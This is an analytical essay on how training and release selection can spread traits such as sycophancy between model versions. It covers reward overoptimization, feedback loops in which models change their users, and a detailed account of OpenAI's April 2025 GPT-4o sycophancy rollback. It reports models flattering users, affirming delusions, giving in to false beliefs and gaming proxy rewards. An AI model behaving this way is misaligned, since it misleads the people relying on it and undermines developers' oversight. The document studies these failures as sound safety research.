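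OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before staff found the cause. Although it never had a Nerdy setting, it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI added an instruction in Codex, its coding tool, to suppress these mentions.

The goblin case is good evidence that a habit can pass between versions without anyone choosing it. OpenAI does not report retraining GPT-5.5 without the goblin examples, so we don't know how much of the habit came from them and how much from other shared parts of the recipe. Users had complained about the overfamiliar style, and GPT-5.5 did not gain customers by mentioning goblins, so the case is not an example of market success. In terms of the Price equation, the habit grew mainly through the second term, which measures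 change during transmission, rather than through selection among versions. Reward did select for the habit within training, but on the developer's own tasks.

Mentions of goblins are easy to search for, but some researchers worry that a model could pass on a trait through text that contains no sign of it. Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They then removed everything except the numbers and fine-tuned a "student" model on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named cats more often than before.

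*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that subliminal learning is fragile. This matters to developers because filtering would give them little protection if the effect occurred whenever one model learned from another. LoRA is a low-compute form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Nief and colleagues repeated the experiment with several small open models, varying the number of additional weights. The effect was strongest with an intermediate number and weaker with very few or very many. It disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights.

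The effect also depended on the student seeing the same background instructions in training and testing. In one setup, a student named wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers before training. After training, the figure rose to 50.4 per cent when the test used the same instructions, but only to 12.9 per cent when the researchers removed them.

These results make it doubtful that traits pass between major versions through subliminal learning, since developers probably train those versions more fully than LoRA does. They don't rule it out, because Cloud and colleagues also found the effect when they fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI does not disclose the method that service uses. For now, ordinary inheritance is much better supported, as when the goblins reached another model even though they were visible in the training data.

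### How well the choice among versions meets Lewontin's conditions

Developers have many variants to choose from, at least before release. Meta had 27 on Arena in one month, and OpenAI tests many adjustments for each update. But candidates from one developer are similar, often sharing a base model and most of their training data. If all of them flatter users, picking the best one cannot remove flattery. The same is true of influence-seeking, which could be present in every candidate or in none. Models from different companies vary more, but there are only a few leading companies.

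Some versions also succeed far more than others. In a release review, the company may keep one candidate and drop the rest. Most of the review's measures are the developer's own tests, so only part of this is outcome-based selection. Market selection is more directly outcome-based, but customers choose whole products and often move to whatever model their provider releases next.

Inheritance is the most complicated condition. Traits clearly pass from one version to the next, sometimes by accident, as the goblins did. But Lewontin's condition also requires successful versions to have successful successors, and there is little sign of this yet. *State of AI* found that no group of new users stayed with Gemini 2.0 Flash for long, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, released months later, had one of the most loyal groups. The two models differ in size and price, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no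 reason to think that a version's success reliably passes to its successor. A failed variant can also contribute to later versions through the prompts it collected or the answers it wrote.

The choice among versions therefore meets Lewontin's conditions, but a version's success is only loosely linked to whether it is copied. Developers can strengthen that link by using the same signal to train a model and to choose it. In the April 2025 update, OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training and among the measures in its A/B tests. Because the tests partly measured approval, they were poorly suited to catching the mistake of training a model to win approval.

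## How strong selection is under periodic releases and under continuous updates

A developer that releases whichever candidate its users like best also selects for any trait that tends to go with being liked, such as flattery. Simple statistics show how far one such choice can move the trait. Comparing this with continuous updates is harder, because a loop that updates the weights every few hours usually adjusts a single model many times instead of choosing among finished ones.

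### Choosing the best of n candidates

Suppose a developer trains n candidates independently, scores each on user approval and releases the one with the highest score. If approval and flattery both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution across the candidates, the released model will on average be more flattering than the typical candidate by

shift = r × m × s.

Here r is the correlation between approval and flattery, and s is the standard deviation of flattery across the candidates. The expected maximum, m, is how far above the mean the largest of n random draws from a normal distribution lies on average, in standard deviations.

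Meta tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena, and for that many candidates m is about 2. If the correlation is 0.3, the shift is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 standard deviations. If the candidates praise a bad business plan 20 per cent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the released model would praise it about 21.2 per cent of the time. The correlation, average and standard deviation are illustrative.

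A different formula limits how much the choice can change the candidates in all respects together:

KL(released ‖ candidates) ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n.

KL is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here between the models a developer would release under this rule and the candidates it picks from. The limit is in nats because ln is the natural logarithm. For 27 candidates, it is 3.30 − 0.96, or about 2.3 nats.

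Researchers often treated this formula as exact until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. Their simplest example has two equally likely outcomes, one better than the other. The true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, however many draws are made, while the formula grows without limit. The bound is close to the true divergence when the same outcome rarely turns up twice. The paper studies answers drawn from one model, but the argument also applies to models drawn independently from a pool. If those models were nearly copies of each other, the divergence would be well below the bound.

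| Candidates | Expected maximum (standard deviations) | Divergence at most (nats) | Trait shift at correlation 0.3 (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 2.33 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.62 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 5.91 | 0.97 |

Extra candidates add less and less. Going from 27 to 1,000 takes 37 times as many models but doesn't even double the shift.

Choosing among candidates also can't produce a trait that none of them has, although gradient descent can. But if 1 per cent of candidates have a trait and always beat those without it, the best of 27 will have it about 24 per cent of the time.

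### A year of releases and a year of updates

Suppose a developer releases five updates a year, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, and picks the best of 27 candidates each time. If every new batch starts from the last winner with the same spread and the same correlation, flattery would rise by 5 × 0.6 = 3 standard deviations in a year, and the model that praised a bad plan 20 per cent of the time would do so 26 per cent of the time. If only half of each winner's lead passed to the next batch, the batches would drift about half as far. Real inheritance may be even weaker, since there is little evidence so far that successful versions have successful successors.

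A loop that updates every five hours makes at most about 1,750 updates a year, 350 times as many as a developer that releases every ten weeks. If every update moved the trait by 0.6 standard deviations, the yearly shift would be more than 1,000 standard deviations, which is absurd. One reason an update can't be treated like a release is that it uses only five hours of feedback, a very small part of what a developer collects in ten weeks. If the same amount of feedback moves the weights by the same amount, a year of feedback moves them about equally far on either schedule.

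Small batches are also noisy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for how much of a measured lead is real when the measurement is true quality plus independent random noise:

real share = V / (V + N),

where V is the variance of true quality and N is the variance of the noise. Suppose ten weeks of ratings make N one hundredth of V, so that 99 per cent of a candidate's measured lead is real. With 350 times less data, N would be about 3.5 times V, and only 22 per cent would be real. The rest is luck, which partly cancels out over many updates. For instance, 1,750 random pushes of equal size add up to only about 42 times one push.

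But a continuous loop could match the 3 standard deviations from the five releases if each of its 1,750 updates moved flattery by only 0.0017 standard deviations in the same direction. A test that compared each update with the one before would almost certainly miss a change that small, so the developer would have to compare the current model with one from months earlier.

### Optimising a proxy too far

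The shift formula assumes that the correlation between score and trait stays the same however strongly the developer selects, but experiments suggest that it changes. A reward model that predicts human preferences well on ordinary answers can predict them poorly on the highest-scoring answers found by training.

Gao's team measured this in 2022. Human ratings are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the human raters and called its score the gold score. They trained other reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices and used these as proxies. Then they raised the proxy score in two ways, by drawing n answers and keeping the best, and by reinforcement learning. The gold score rose at first and then fell, even while the proxy score kept rising. It followed these curves:

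best of n: gold score = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b·ln d)

The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the model it started from. The constants a and b have different values for each method. Roughly, a describes the early gain and b describes how soon that gain turns into a loss. Under the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = a/2b and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, it returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n curve to data with n up to 1,000, then tested it successfully with n up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more rating data slowed the decline.

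Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting model than best-of-n did for the same improvement, so Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare how strongly different methods optimise. We therefore can't use the limit of 2.3 nats for a choice among 27 versions to judge whether that choice is stronger or weaker than a week of online updates. Reinforcement learning and best-of-n looked much more alike when the researchers compared them at equal proxy scores.

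Frequent updates have an advantage here, because the developer can collect fresh ratings of the current model and train a new proxy. If the developer covers the distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model in each, the formula becomes

gold score = d(a − b·ln d + b·ln k).

Going from one round to five adds 1.6 × b × d. Going from five to 1,750 adds 5.9 × b × d, which is less than four times the earlier gain for 350 times as many rounds. The 5.9 figure is probably too high, because Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail once rounds become very short, and because the formula assumes that a and b stay constant.

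Fresh ratings also correct only the reward model's errors in predicting what raters prefer. If the raters themselves prefer flattery, frequent updating only makes the selection for flattery more accurate. The experiment could not measure this problem, because its gold score was right by definition.

Later experiments partly support the 2022 results. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. The paper used GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score, and the formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve.

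*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested repeated rounds of RLHF with a small language model and simulated raters. Over four rounds, the proxy came closer to the gold score, but the improvement levelled off after about three. The best method kept all the earlier ratings and restarted the language model from the same checkpoint each round. When training instead continued from the previous round's model, that model could not recover from over-optimising the proxy, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds.

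This result favours versioned training if each version restarts from an old checkpoint. A developer that fine-tunes last month's model to make this month's gets little of the benefit, even though it freezes the weights between releases. The evidence is limited because the language model had only 410 million parameters. Gao and colleagues also warned that their formulas might fail for models that, unlike theirs, are capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

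### When a model changes its own future data

The simulated raters in these experiments kept the same tastes throughout. Real users may change because of the model, and the next model then learns from the changed users. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general mathematical description of this kind of loop. In one example, a bank predicts that a customer has a high risk of default and charges them more interest, which makes default more likely. If the bank retrains on the results, its new model learns partly from defaults that the old one helped to cause.

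Let θ (theta) stand for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the data that people produce after the developer deploys that model. A loss function measures how badly a model does on a piece of data. At each round t the developer retrains as follows:

θ(t+1) = the parameters with the lowest average loss on data from D(θ(t)).

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model again. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

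ε < γ/β.

The sensitivity ε (epsilon) is the most that the data can shift when the parameters change by one unit. The loss must curve upwards like a bowl, and γ (gamma) is its minimum curvature. The smoothness constant β (beta) limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the data or parameters change. Above the threshold, retraining can fail to converge.

Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, use a simple case in which the model predicts an average and the prediction moves that average. To make it concrete, let θ be the number of compliments a chatbot gives in a typical conversation, and let the developer retrain it to match the number users want. People who have never used the chatbot want μ (mu) compliments, and each compliment it gives raises the number they want by ε. Retraining then gives

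θ(t+1) = μ + εθ(t).

Suppose μ = 1, so new users want one compliment, and the first chatbot gives one. If ε = 0.5, the next versions give 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and 1.94 compliments, approaching μ/(1 − ε) = 2. The chatbot ends up giving twice as many compliments as people originally wanted, although every version matched what its developer had just measured. If ε = 1.2, the numbers are 2.2, 3.64, 5.37, 7.44 and 9.93, and they keep growing. Here γ and β both equal 1, so the threshold is ε = 1.

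### Faster updates with the same end point

Now suppose that the developer updates the chatbot continuously. Its parameters move towards what users currently want at a speed λ (lambda):

dθ/dt = λ(μ + εθ − θ).

The left side is the rate at which θ changes over time. It is zero when θ = μ/(1 − ε), exactly the fixed point under periodic releases. The full solution is

θ(t) = θ* + (θ(0) − θ*)·e^(−λ(1 − ε)t),

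where θ* is the fixed point, θ(0) is the starting value and e is about 2.718. With ε = 0.5 the difference from 2 shrinks steadily. With ε = 1.2 the exponent is positive, so the chatbot moves further and further from the fixed point, as it did with separate releases. Increasing λ makes either process faster but does not move the fixed point.

Freezing the weights therefore doesn't break this loop if the developer uses each version's data to train the next. It slows the loop and gives people time to intervene. With five releases a year and ε = 0.5, the chatbot would reach 1.97 compliments after a year. The developer would have about ten weeks after the first retraining to notice the rise from 1 to 1.5 and decide whether to allow more. A loop that caught up completely every five hours could take the same five steps in just over a day, but only if users changed their expectations that quickly.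 They would probably take weeks, in which case users' habits, rather than the update schedule, would limit the loop's speed.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues compare the two schedules, which they call greedy and lazy deployment. A greedy developer updates the model after every piece of data and deploys each update immediately. A lazy developer makes many updates using data from the same deployed model before releasing the result. Below the threshold, both reach the same stable model.

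The lazy schedule can need far fewer deployments than the greedy one, though it uses more data. If the constant factors were equal, which the theory does not guarantee, reducing the average squared error to 0.01 would take about 100 greedy deployments, or about 10 lazy ones if the amount of data between releases grew with the square of the release number. In simulations, lazy deployment worked better than greedy deployment when people reacted strongly to the model, but worse when they reacted weakly. A developer that releases rarely may therefore reach the stable point in fewer releases than one that releases constantly.

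Much of this theory may not apply to language models. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) still states the convergence theorem with its original conditions and no guarantee if any of them fails. One condition is a bowl-shaped loss, which neural networks generally don't have. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) adds that people often don't react smoothly to predictions. For example, if a doctor treats everyone above a certain risk score, a small change in a patient's score can abruptly change the patient's outcome. The paper's method avoids assumptions about people's reactions by choosing at random among several models. But it requires a convex loss, and the number of deployments it needs grows with the number of parameters, so it gives no useful figure for a model with billions of them. The compliments example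 is best understood as a counterexample to the claim that frozen weights prevent feedback, not as a forecast.

A stable point isn't necessarily good either. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a case in which retraining converges to the only stable model, and that model has the highest possible loss on the data that results from deploying it. A developer that only checked whether retraining had stopped changing the model would miss the problem.

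### When the schedule or the starting point matters

The schedule can matter when people react against the model. Suppose each compliment the chatbot gives makes users want 1.2 fewer, so ε = −1.2. With μ = 1, complete retraining at each release produces 1, −0.2, 1.24, −0.49 and so on compliments, swinging more widely each time, where a negative number might mean insults. Continuous updating makes small corrections, so it settles at about 0.45 without overshooting. The large steps cause the swings. Periodic releases could also settle at about 0.45, even with the weights frozen between them, if each release moved only part of the way toward what users want.

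Users may also learn how the developer responds. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) shows that the outcome can then depend on who adapts faster. If a company changes its spam filter only every few months, spammers write whatever gets past the current one. If the company retrains it every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, the spammers do better to send emails that will make the retrained filter lenient. Drivers for ride-sharing companies have similarly logged off together until the pricing algorithm raised fares. An organised group might also be able to steer a chatbot that updated daily from user ratings. Five releases a year would make this slower and easier to notice.

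Faster updating isn't always worse for the people involved. In one standard prediction problem, Zrnic and colleagues find that both the company and its users prefer the outcome in which the company adapts faster. But their result assumes a large difference in speed between the two and users who learn well from experience, so it provides little evidence about users who never consider how their ratings affect the model.

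Early accidents may also become permanent. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a process in which users pick their favourite of several outputs, the developer trains the next model on their picks, and users' tastes move towards what the model produces. If the developer trains only on these picks, the process has many possible end points, and at each one the model produces a single kind of output that users have come to prefer. An output that starts with a large enough advantage in both the model and users' tastes takes over completely. If the developer adds enough reference data from a fixed source in every round, there is only one end point, wherever the process starts.

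A simpler calculation, in which users' tastes stay fixed, shows that reference data can matter far more than how often the developer updates. Suppose half of a model's answers are flattering and each round of user picks multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by 1.2. If the developer trains only on the picks, 71 per cent of answers are flattering after five rounds and nearly all are after 50. If half of the training data in every round instead comes from a fixed reference collection in which half the answers flatter, the share settles at about 54 per cent and stays there even after thousands more rounds.

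### An outer loop that rewards changing the users

Retraining in the compliments example changes people without any reward for changing them, because each model only fits data people have already produced. Training that included the model's effect on people could change them more. *Performative Prediction* gives the example of a biased coin whose bias shifts towards whatever the model predicts. With an initial bias of 0.1 and a sensitivity of 0.2, repeated retraining settles on a predicted bias of 0.125. When the model's influence on the coin is included, the model with the lowest loss predicts about 0.167, because a more biased coin is easier to predict.

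In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) study whether selection could reward a system for influencing its users even when ordinary training does not. They distinguish between an incentive that exists and one that affects learning. For example, a news recommender that predicts clicks would do better if its users became more predictable. But if training never connects today's recommendation with tomorrow's users, the recommender won't learn to make them more predictable, and the incentive stays hidden.

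In one test, a learner repeatedly plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating loses the learner half a point now and earns it one extra point in the next round. A learner that always cooperates averages 0 points a round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers trained the learners to maximize only their score in the current round, so they should always defect, and under ordinary training they almost always did.

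Krueger's team then added an outer loop called population-based training. Several learners train at once, and at regular intervals the loop replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth, making small random changes to the copies' learning settings. This closely resembles breeding, and it meets all three of Lewontin's conditions. Although the reward had not changed, the learners now often cooperated, because cooperating learners scored better when the outer loop compared them. Larger populations and shorter intervals between comparisons made cooperation more common.

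The outer loop could produce cooperation without a longer time horizon, even when it compared learners after every step. This is probably because a learner that is cooperating now was usually cooperating just before and is collecting the benefit. Another algorithm, Q-learning, kept cooperating in three of five runs with no outer loop. Developers therefore can't rely on telling a system to ignore the future, since the details of the training method can bring the incentive back.

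The researchers also built a toy news service in which reading about a topic increases a user's interest in it, and users who dislike the top article visit less often. Adding the outer loop made the recommender accurate sooner. It also made users' interests change faster and further, and sped up changes in the mix of users. Krueger and colleagues built these effects into the simulation, so the experiment doesn't measure how easily real people change. The experiment does show that selecting among learners by accuracy can increase a change nobody asked for. The increase appeared only among learners that were right more than 60 per cent of the time, which suggests that more capable systems may be better at exploiting such an incentive.

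An A/B test can act as an outer loop in the same way. A developer might train every candidate on tasks that never reward it for changing users, then keep the one whose users return most often. A candidate that makes people dependent on it would score well because they keep returning, even though its weights stay frozen during the test. This is the most direct reason to doubt that versioned training removes the pressure to influence users. The pressure is probably much weaker than in the experiment, because developers make few such choices a year and don't simply copy the winner's weights each time. An automated system that kept many variants running and copied the best every few hours would be much closer to what Krueger and colleagues tested.

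They also tried a remedy, context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner benefits from any change it made. This removed most of the cooperation in the simple tests but did not work in the news service. A developer could try something similar by moving users between versions during an A/B test, so that no version got all the credit for habits it had created, though a version could still win by changing users within a single visit.

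## The GPT-4o sycophancy update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI trained a new version of GPT-4o partly on users' ratings and released it partly because trial users liked it. Four days after the rollout began, the company started to withdraw it because it flattered people too much. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of what is true or good for them. The version's weights stayed frozen while it was in use, so the case shows how far users' reactions can shape a model without any online update.

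OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April, with few details. Its second, on 2 May, describes at length how the company trains and reviews its models. That November, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) added the internal history in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of them anonymous.

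### From the winning candidate to the withdrawal

Engineers had built many candidates for the April update, each with a slightly different training recipe. They kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety tests and tried these on some users. Staff called the winner HH. According to four employees, users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't report the size of either difference.

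Return rates had not always mattered at OpenAI. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told the reporters that hiring an audience measurement firm in early 2023 was controversial because some colleagues didn't see why it mattered whether people used the product.

The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, called Model Behavior, also tried HH before release. A member of the team told the reporters that HH felt off. It was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users in over-the-top language. OpenAI released it anyway, and events then moved quickly:

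- On Thursday 24 April, OpenAI began the rollout.
- On Friday 25 April, it completed the rollout. Chief executive Sam Altman announced on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality".
- On Saturday 26 April, staff were watching early usage and feedback while users posted examples of the model's flattery.
- On Sunday 27 April, the company concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation.
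- On Monday 28 April, it began returning all users to the previous version.

One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Fortune described a screenshot in which the model enthusiastically encouraged someone who said they felt like both a god and a prophet. OpenAI later wrote that, besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

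The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, compared the system prompt before and after the Sunday night patch. OpenAI had removed an instruction to match the user's "vibe" and tone, and added one to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". The old wording may have made the flattery worse. But OpenAI has since written that system prompts affect a model's answers less than training does, and it evidently didn't think a new prompt was enough, because it began withdrawing the weights the next day.

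### How several good changes made a bad model

The April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, new work on memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

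An invented example shows how this can happen. A user asks whether to spend their savings on a shop that sells only left shoes. An honest answer explains why the shop would fail, and a flattering one calls the idea bold. The primary signal gives the honest answer 8 points and the flattering one 5. The thumbs signal gives them 4 and 9. Training uses a weighted average of the two:

total reward = w × primary + (1 − w) × thumbs

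| Weight on the primary signal (w) | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 7.2 | 5.8 |
| 0.7 | 6.8 | 6.2 |
| 0.6 | 6.4 | 6.6 |

Suppose the old recipe has w = 0.8 and engineers propose two changes that each lower w by 0.1. If they test either change alone, the honest answer still scores higher. If they combine the two, w falls to 0.6, below the 0.625 at which the answers tie, and the flattering answer leads by 0.2 points, although both signals score each answer as before. Reinforcement learning repeatedly favours the higher-scoring kind of answer, so even this small lead can be enough to change how a model usually behaves.

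OpenAI has not published the actual weights it used, and it called its explanation an early assessment. Neither of its accounts mentions retraining the model without the thumbs reward, a test that would have shown how much of the flattery came from that reward. But the employees who spoke to the New York Times gave a similar explanation, saying the company had put too much weight on exchanges users liked.

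It is also unclear whether this use of the thumbs data was new. The programmer Simon Willison, commenting on the second account, was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using the data this way for the first time after collecting it for years. But in the first account, OpenAI said it already used thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback to teach its models. Perhaps the company had previously used the ratings more indirectly and only turned them into a separate reward for this update.

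In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2025) makes an informed guess that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict whether a user would click thumbs up or thumbs down. Such a model learns from ratings of single answers, while the usual kind learns from comparisons between two. Lambert thinks this one was too easy to over-optimise, and adds that reinforcement learning with several rewards will always raise the simplest one. That seems too strong, because the weight given to each reward also matters. Still, a model can add praise to almost any answer far more easily than it can learn to answer chemistry questions correctly.

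Users may also be worse judges of flattery than paid raters. Lambert quotes another researcher, John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. A user who asks about their own business plan may click thumbs down on an honest reply because the news is bad, while a paid rater with no money in the plan may find it easier to prefer that reply.

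Reward models can favour agreement even without thumbs data. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) tested public reward models on factual questions worded to suggest a particular answer. For each question, the researchers scored 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, the responses that agreed scored higher on average. OpenAI's primary signal may have been much better than these models. If it wasn't, it discouraged sycophancy in some conversations and encouraged it in others, even before OpenAI reduced its weight.

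OpenAI had seen cases where memory made sycophancy worse but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Lambert points out that this effect is very hard to test before release, because the developer would need a large set of made-up users with realistic histories.

### How the update got through review

The results of OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, including those for the model's behaviour. These evaluations would have revealed the flattery only if their questions had prompted it and their scoring had penalised it. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models, discouraged it. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation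 in 2022 and that OpenAI was still developing its own.

The A/B tests favoured HH, and later research helps explain why. In the experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people talked to a chatbot about personal conflicts. Those given a sycophantic chatbot rated its answers as better, trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again, but they were less willing to repair the conflict. A developer that looked only at ratings and return rates would have picked the sycophantic chatbot.

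People don't always prefer more flattery, however. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 participants make choices about things like investments and charitable giving, in some cases after talking to a chatbot. One group used an ordinary model, which was already fairly sycophantic, and another used the same model with instructions to be more so. Participants found the second version less useful and less enjoyable, and were somewhat less keen to use it again. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that ordinary models may already be about as validating as people like. If so, A/B tests would favour making a blunt model more flattering, but only up to a point. In April 2025 that point came too late to prevent excessive sycophancy, perhaps because people welcome more validation in a quarrel with a friend than in an investment decision.

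An average can also hide a problem that affects only some conversations. Lambert wonders whether the withdrawn model was a far better assistant for most purposes and failed only at personal reflection and debate. OpenAI wrote afterwards that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus.

OpenAI says some human testers felt the model was slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing because they were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But three employees told the New York Times that the Model Behavior team set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if that discussion never reached the formal test reports. If the employees are right, though, the people who made the decision could have known that the model was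 sycophantic, not just that it seemed off.

Lambert is fairly sympathetic to the decision to release the update. He estimates that a release involves hundreds of signals, and that nearly all the measurable ones favoured this update. Researchers spend their careers trying to raise scores and find it hard to hold back a model because of a feeling. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, is much harsher. He would give the expert testers a veto unless someone could persuade them that their unease was mistaken. He also objects that OpenAI promised a test for sycophancy but tends to test only for faults it already knows about. The next unfamiliar fault would then be just as likely to get through.

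The second objection is more important. A sycophancy test would very probably have caught HH, but staff decided to build one only afterwards, when they knew what to look for.

### Sycophancy in later models

OpenAI used a sycophancy score to train GPT-5, which it released in August 2025. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report published with the model, gives scores on a fixed set of messages that could provoke flattery, with lower scores being better. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 model 0.052 and the version that reasons before answering 0.040. In early A/B tests on real conversations, GPT-5 was sycophantic 69 per cent less often than GPT-4o with free users and 75 per cent less often with paying users.

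The comparison uses the GPT-4o in service by then, so it doesn't show how GPT-5 compares with HH. OpenAI also used the score as a reward in training, which makes a good result less impressive. A model can learn to avoid only the flattery that the grader recognises and keep the rest. Measuring real conversations helps, but if OpenAI graded them in the same way, both measurements would miss the same flattery.

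Independent tests support a large improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, had another language model play a user with conspiratorial, manic or pseudo-scientific ideas. Each conversation lasted 20 turns, and two research assistants graded every answer. In the ordinary ChatGPT interface, GPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as GPT-5, counting flattery, reinforcement of delusions, escalation and bad advice. But GPT-5 was still sycophantic and rarely pushed back.

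After the withdrawal, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, asked in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now* what tests for sycophancy would have shown if OpenAI had run them. The answer may depend on how the tester reaches the model. In their experiment, Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through the API, the connection software developers use, as in the chat interface. GPT-5 behaved slightly better through the API. They also found that the same API model gave opposite results when tested two months apart. Outsiders may therefore be testing something quite different from what the public uses, even when the name is the same.

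More recent models still give in when users keep insisting. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user argue for a mistaken belief or a stereotype for up to 25 turns. The simulated user chose each new argument in response to the model's last answer. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model ended up asserting the user's claim.

| Model | False belief, within 5 turns | False belief, within 25 turns | Stereotype, within 5 turns | Stereotype, within 25 turns |
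|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 65 | 0 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 74 | 9 | 21 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 92 | 30 | 55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 97 | 41 | 62 |

In 2 to 8 per cent of the cases counted in the false-belief figures, the model never gave the right answer. Claude Sonnet 5 also acted as the judge, though a human who checked 100 verdicts agreed with 88 of them. Few real users would argue for 25 turns about how a traffic light detects cars, and giving in is not the same as flattery. But where Tang and colleagues could read a model's written reasoning, it still contained the correct position in 50 to 89 per cent of the collapses they analysed, so in those cases the model had not forgotten the answer or come to doubt it.

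Sycophancy also varies with the subject of the conversation. Willison quotes a 2026 Anthropic study of people asking Claude for personal guidance, which found sycophantic behaviour in 38 per cent of conversations about spirituality and 25 per cent of those about relationships. Anthropic described these two subjects as exceptions.

There is no good evidence of a steady rise in flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies and found no clear trend over time. This counts against the simple story that competition makes each generation of models more flattering than the last. It is compatible with developers having resisted a pressure towards flattery since 2025, and also with users not wanting much more flattery than they already get.

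### Approval as a proxy

The April update is a clear case of a developer using deployment data to optimise a proxy. Users rated answers from earlier versions, OpenAI turned the ratings into a reward for training the next one, and other users' reactions helped it choose among the resulting models. OpenAI was selecting between frozen versions based on outcomes, so the case counts against the strong form of the argument from versioned training.

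A reward for approval is enough to explain everything OpenAI reported, including the eagerness to keep conversations going, so the episode is not evidence that the model sought influence. Flattery did help HH win the A/B test, but a trait can help a model get released without the model aiming at release. HH also flattered its expert testers, who were the people most likely to object, and they did. A model that was trying to get deployed and understood how OpenAI chooses its releases would have done better to flatter trial users and be restrained with the testers. In Mallen and Shlegeris's terms, HH looks much more like a kludge, with a learned habit of pleasing, than like a schemer.

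Adler describes the model as disobeying OpenAI's goals and deceiving users with false flattery. That is a fair description of the behaviour, but it fits the failing proxies in Part I of Christiano's 2019 story, not the influence-seekers in Part II. Neither of OpenAI's accounts suggests that the model wanted power.

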